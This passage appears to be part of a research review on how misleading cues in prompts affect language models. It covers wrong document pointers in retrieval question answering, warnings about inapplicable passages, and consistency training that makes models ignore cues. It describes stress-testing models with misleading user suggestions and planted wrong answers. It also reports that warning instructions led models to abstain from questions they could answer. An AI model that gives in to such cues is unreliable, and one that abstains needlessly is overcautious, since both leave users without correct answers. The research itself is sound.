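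In the attention cue experiments, the prompt always contains the gold documents, along with the accurate but irrelevant ones that a wrong cue names. By analogy with the wage questions, those irrelevant documents should do little harm by themselves. If so, a wrong cue lowers accuracy mainly because it keeps the model from finding or using the gold documents, not because the named documents lead it to believe something else. The analogy is loose, because comparing two short passages is much easier than searching 18 documents for two linked facts. Distractors can also do some harm without a cue, as Cuconasu and colleagues found.

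The comparison also suggests that a wrong attention cue would be most dangerous when a search system fails to retrieve the gold document and then endorses a passage about the wrong year, because the model has nothing better to compare that passage with. Even without an endorsement, the inapplicable passage misled models in 29% of cases where the gold document was missing.

### Instructions to disregard what does not apply

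The simplest remedy is to warn the model, but an early attempt had little success. In *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024) added sentences such as "The true answer is No" to questions that models able to process both images and text had answered correctly. Even when the prompt warned of misleading content, about 70% of the answers became wrong. The rate is high partly because they built their test from questions that had already misled at least six of twelve models.

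In a more specific instruction, Wang and colleagues told the model to answer only from passages that applied to the question, not to correct those passages from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if no passage applied or the applicable ones conflicted. The figures are again averages in percent.

| Passages in the prompt | Outcome | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
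|---|---|---|---|
| inapplicable only | wrong answer it supports | 29.26 | 15.06 |
| inapplicable only | "Insufficient information" | 12.17 | 77.85 |
| inapplicable only | right answer | 56.84 | 6.99 |
| sound only | right answer | 98.68 | 91.26 |
| sound and inapplicable | right answer | 98.82 | 93.84 |
| sound and false | "Insufficient information" | 1.74 | 44.48 |

When the prompt contained only an inapplicable passage, the instruction halved how often the models chose the false answer, but it also removed nearly all the right answers. The models knew those answers from memory, which the instruction told them not to use, so they were mostly obeying it when they abstained. The instruction removed about 50 points of right answers and about 16 points of wrong ones, counting the other wrong options. If abstaining does neither good nor harm, this is an improvement only when a wrong answer does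 at least three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That could be true for a question about a drug dose, but probably not for a trivia question.

The rows that contain a sound passage are more relevant to attention cues, because prompts with attention cues also contain the gold documents. In those rows, the instruction barely helped, since inapplicable passages had hardly misled the models without it, and it lowered accuracy by 5 points, partly by making the models too cautious. Exact match scores a refusal as zero, so a similar instruction in the MuSiQue prompt could increase the measured loss from a wrong cue even if it replaced confident errors with refusals.

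A warning about the cue itself might work better, for example "The document numbers above may be wrong, so check the other documents too." It would not require the model to abstain. But a model that followed the warning would presumably also rely less on correct numbers, so the test would have to include both correct and wrong cues.

### Training a model to give the same answer with and without a cue

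Training has reduced the effect of wrong cues more than warnings have. Dang and colleagues further trained twelve models on 2,000 examples that contained misleading cues. The share of correct answers that changed to wrong fell to 6.97% for cues that stated a wrong answer and 32.77% for cues that only hinted at one. This measure doesn't show whether a model still uses helpful cues, because a model that ignores every cue gets a perfect score.

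Consistency training is a more general method with the same limitation. It uses pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a cue, and trains the model to respond to the prompt with the cue as it did to the prompt without it, whether or not the cue is right.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four variants of consistency training, which differ in what has to match with and without the cue. Output matching trains the model to write the answer it gave without the cue. Activation matching compares the model's internal states, and attention matching compares its attention weights. Rate matching samples many answers and rewards the model for choosing the option the cue names about as often with the cue as without it.

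Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, introduced attention matching so that a misleading sentence would not redirect where the model attends. For each token in the text that both prompts share, every attention head has one set of weights without the cue, *P*, and another with it, *Q*. The training reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, averaged over tokens, heads and layers:

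$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The divergence ranges from zero, when the two sets are identical, to a maximum of 0.69. Suppose that without a cue, a head divides its weight equally between two documents, and that adding a cue changes the split to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.10, and training would push the split back towards equality. Gautam and colleagues take *P* from the original model, so the target stays fixed during training.

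In their own tests on five models, attention matching lowered the effect of a user's wrong suggestion to about 2% of its original size on new questions. According to Gupta and colleagues, who examined the test code, the questions were new but the cues used the same wordings as in training. Their own test is stricter. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 questions with cues like "I believe the best solution is B, any disagreements?" Then they tested new questions, both with this kind of cue and with five kinds that the models had not met in training:

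- an earlier reply in which the model itself seems to have given the wrong answer
- a distracting fact about the wrong option
- an argument for it
- worked examples in which the same question appears with the wrong answer
- worked examples in which a small square marks each answer, with another square on the wrong option

For questions that a model answered correctly without a cue, the table shows the percentage on which a wrong cue made it give the option the cue named.

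| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, new kinds | Llama, trained cue | Llama, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| output matching | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| activation matching | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| attention matching | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| rate matching | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

Every variant reduced susceptibility to the kind of cue it was trained on, with a smaller benefit for new kinds. The benefit for new kinds is an average, and some results got worse. For example, output matching raised Llama's susceptibility to a distracting argument from 50.9% to 74.3%. Rate matching appears to work best, but its result on Gemma is partly an artifact. The trained Gemma model answered "D" to more than half of the questions when there was no cue, and a model that favors one letter will often fail to follow cues that name other letters.

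If training on one kind of answer cue transfers only partly to other answer cues, it probably transfers even less to attention cues, which name no option. Training directly on attention cues would be the safer plan.

### Correct cues lose their effect too

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the trained models could still benefit from a correct cue. They took questions that a model got wrong without a cue and added a cue naming either the right answer or another wrong option. Before training, Llama followed the correct cue on 66% of these questions and the wrong one on 56%. After attention matching, these rates fell to 21% and 17%. The other variants gave a similar result on both models. The drop for correct cues ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

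This outcome is unsurprising, because a model can always match the training target by ignoring the cue. About a fifth of the training cues named the right answer, but that did not help much, because the target was still the model's own answer without the cue. For Llama, that answer differed from the correct cue on 114 of those 239 questions, and on these the training taught the model to reject a correct cue.

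Gupta and colleagues therefore tried to make the targets depend on whether the cue was right. In one version of output matching, they replaced a wrong target with the right answer if the cue named the right answer, and dropped the question if the cue was wrong too. On Gemma, ordinary output matching had reduced how often the model followed correct cues by 38 points and wrong cues by 30. The new version reduced these rates by 24 and 23 points. The model kept more of the benefit of correct cues but resisted wrong ones less, and it was still far from distinguishing the two.

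The effect of training also depended on the cue's position. When training cues always came before the question, attention matching removed 92% of Llama's wrong-cue following for test cues in the same position, but only 5% for test cues at the end of the prompt. Varying the position during training improved resistance to cues at the end, though on Llama it also halved the effect of output matching for cues at the front. A developer who trains a model on attention cues placed before the documents therefore can't assume that the protection will hold for cues placed after them.

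Attention matching would have a further drawback if applied to attention cues. By definition, it penalizes any shift of attention weight towards the named documents, whether or not they are the right ones. If correct cues help because of that shift, the training would remove their benefit along with the harm of wrong ones.

A more promising approach is to reward models for correct answers rather than for answers that stay the same when a cue is added. Gupta and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which the cue named the correct answer half the time and models earned a reward for answering correctly either way. Those models still performed well when the cue was right. Attention cues seem well suited to this kind of training. Question sets like MuSiQue record which documents are gold, so a program could write any number of correct and wrong cues. The model could also learn to check the documents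 a cue names, whereas a stranger's claim that the answer is B gives it no document to check. Gupta and colleagues report no results that show whether this training would work for attention cues.

### The price of ignoring cues

*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) compares models that rate image quality, some trained with cues that matched the true ratings and others with unrelated cues. It measures how well a model's ranking of the images agrees with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The models that had learned to ignore cues scored between 0.81 and 0.83 whatever the cue. Those that had learned to rely on a numerical hint scored 0.88 when the hint was right and −0.01 when it was reversed.

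Ravikiran and Vohra's results are more favorable to cues. With the neutral filler sentence, the models answered 49.9% of questions correctly. A correct answer from an expert raised this to 84.9%, and a wrong one lowered it to 30.0%. By the same break-even calculation as for half-correct cues, a model that ignored the expert would do better only if the expert were right less than about 36% of the time. For the majority, whose answers moved accuracy to 73.8% when correct and 44.6% when wrong, the threshold is about 18%. These thresholds are calculated from the published averages, which leave out invalid replies.

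Whether a model should follow attention cues can depend on where the evidence is. Suppose the two document numbers in a cue are always both right or both wrong. Based on the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues published for Qwen2.5-32B on MuSiQue, when both gold documents are at the beginning, training the model to ignore cues would improve its accuracy unless the cues were right more than 68% of the time. When both are at the end, following the cues would improve accuracy even if they were right only slightly more than a quarter of the time.
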